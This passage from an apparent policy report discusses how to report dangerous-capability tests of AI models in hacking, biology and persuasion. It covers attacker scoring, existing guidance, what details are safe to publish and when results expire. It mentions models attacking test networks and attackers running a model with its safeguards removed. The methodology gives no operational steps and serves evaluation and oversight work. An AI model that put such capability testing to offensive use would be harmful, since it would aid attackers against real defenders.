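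Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, uses a more detailed description. Evaluators score an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires, with more points for a harder attack. The next table gives the scores for an invented attack under the general method, first for an expert and then for a layperson whose AI system does the work.

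| What the attack requires | Expert without AI | Layperson with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One month: 4 points | One day: 0 points |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layperson: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to the product | Moderately difficult: 4 | Moderately difficult: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 14 | 4 |

If the easiest successful attack scores 14 points, the product counts as resisting attackers of "enhanced-basic" ability, the second-lowest level. At 4 points, it doesn't qualify for any level. The product hasn't changed, but its old rating is now wrong because attackers need less expertise and time.

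The five headings work well for the attacker's side of the reporting form, but the points are harder to apply because someone has to decide how to classify the AI system. A model that anyone can use is arguably standard equipment, while one its developer offers only to approved defenders is closer to specialised equipment. The method also has no heading for a defender who notices the attack and responds.

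RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) uses five security levels for protecting a model's parameters from theft. Each level corresponds to a more capable attacker than the last, from an amateur to a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. At the third level, defences should probably stop an operation comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million.

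Describing attackers by their people, time and money makes the levels easy to understand, and testers should copy that. But AI weakens the connection between money and people. At the median cost of a successful run on Zero Energy, $1 million would buy almost 6,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, though only for an attacker who could get the model without its safeguards. The levels are also expert judgements about which attackers a set of defences would probably stop, and they don't include measured success rates.

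None of these systems works for persuasion, because how hard a person is to persuade depends on the subject. Someone who is hard to persuade about abortion may be easy to persuade about student athletes' pay, whereas a safe resists a drill equally well whatever the burglar wants. An audience rating would have to name the subject, which would leave it with little advantage over filling in the form.

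### What current guidance requires

Existing guidance covers most of the attacker's side of the form and rather little of the opponent's.

| Guidance | Closest requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, for chemical and biological tests | Explain the threat, how the model was used, and how people performed for comparison | Which real obstacles the test left out, such as supplier screening |
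| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Give the model the kind of help that likely attackers would have, and make results valid outside the test | The skill, tools and warning of any defender |
| UK institute's principles for testing safeguards | Specify which attackers the safeguards should stop | Opponents other than the safeguards |
| NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks | Explain what the benchmark measures and how the test was run | Human defenders, listeners and laboratory novices |

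STREAM comes closest for biology, asking for details of the people whose performance serves as a baseline, including their qualifications. Another of OpenAI's biology tests shows why those details matter. Astra scored 48% on questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures, against an indicative threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. A reader who saw only "above expert level" wouldn't know that the comparison rested on 12 people, or that it was a written test with no laboratory work.

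The EU code, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, is more demanding about attackers than about defenders. A company could give its model excellent tools and a huge budget, test it on a network with no defenders, and satisfy the rule about realistic attackers. The requirement that results be valid outside the test should prevent the company from applying that result to a bank with a security team, but it doesn't specify which facts about the defender to publish. In its rules on model theft, the code already asks companies to name the attackers their security is meant to stop. Asking for the same information about defenders in hacking tests would be a small step.

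The safeguard principles from the UK institute (AISI) fit the form well because the safeguards are the opponent in those tests. For its own hacking tests, AISI goes further than any of this guidance requires. A good description of the opponent can also be short. In a few sentences, AISI's report of Claude Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones described the kind of network the model could attack, noted that access had already been gained, and listed the missing defences.

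Regulators could reasonably worry that a longer form would add paperwork without improving the tests. They could therefore require only four items in any public summary: the opponent, the attacker's budget and starting access, the number of runs, and any known faults. Most evaluators already record all four.

### How much detail is safe to publish

OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system, their detailed configurations and the attack methods, because some machines may still have the flaws. Irregular left out technical details for the same reason. These decisions are sensible, because a precise description of a weak opponent can help attackers find others like it.

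But most of the form is of little use to an attacker. Irregular did not name the browser but disclosed that its sandbox was off, which changes the meaning of the result. Testers can usually publish the type of target, the categories of protection and how recently the target was updated without naming it. They can give the names and the exact configuration to the software's maintainers and to a government institute, then publish them once most users have installed the fix.

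Until the full report comes out, readers have to trust the tester. The tester can reduce this problem by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. When the report comes out, readers can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that it is the one the tester originally wrote.

Reporting biology results requires more caution, because there may be no equivalent of a software update to fix a weakness that a report reveals. A detailed list of the mistakes that made novices fail would also show readers how to avoid them. OpenAI keeps its scenarios for biological misuse private and shares them with selected outside experts. A public report can still give the participants' training, the time allowed, the success rates and the kinds of obstacle that the test included.

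In persuasion tests, the attacker's instructions are usually the sensitive part. Details of the audience are much safer to publish, as long as they don't identify particular groups as easy victims of scams. Similarly, testers of real organisations should describe the organisation without naming it, for example as "a regional hospital".

Secrecy also hurts defenders, because a company that doesn't know which protections failed can't tell whether it relies on the same ones. Testers should publish a detail if withholding it would mainly spare them embarrassment, as with a misconfigured router or a large number of failed attempts.

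### When a result is out of date

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that the model met the threshold. Anyone who accurately quoted the August statement in October would therefore have described the model wrongly.

Failures usually go out of date sooner than successes. If a model has beaten a particular network, that network can still be beaten as long as nobody changes it. A failure may no longer hold once someone uses a newer model, a bigger budget or better scaffolding. Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets applies to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and nobody should cite it as evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would fail too.

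Testers should mark a result as out of date when any of these things happens:

- A later attacker gets a clearly different result against the same opponent.
- The opponent no longer resembles the real targets.
- Someone finds a fault that could have changed the conclusion.
- The test stops distinguishing between models. OpenAI has retired two of its older hacking tests for this reason.
- The threshold that the test was meant to check changes.

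A review date also helps in case nobody notices any of these. Under the EU code, companies generally have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. That is too long for hacking results at the current pace, since AISI's tests went from a first completed run on The Last Ones to 12 out of 12 on a much harder range in under eight months. A better default would be three months, or the release of the developer's next major model if that comes sooner. A result from a biology trial with novices can reasonably stand for longer if the report clearly names the models the novices used.

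Out-of-date results should stay online with a dated note, because people need them to measure progress. The change log in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does this fairly well. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI recorded that it had corrected the model's scores on a set of health evaluations after finding a misconfiguration. The note should also appear next to the number it affects, since many readers will arrive from a search engine or news story and never see the log.
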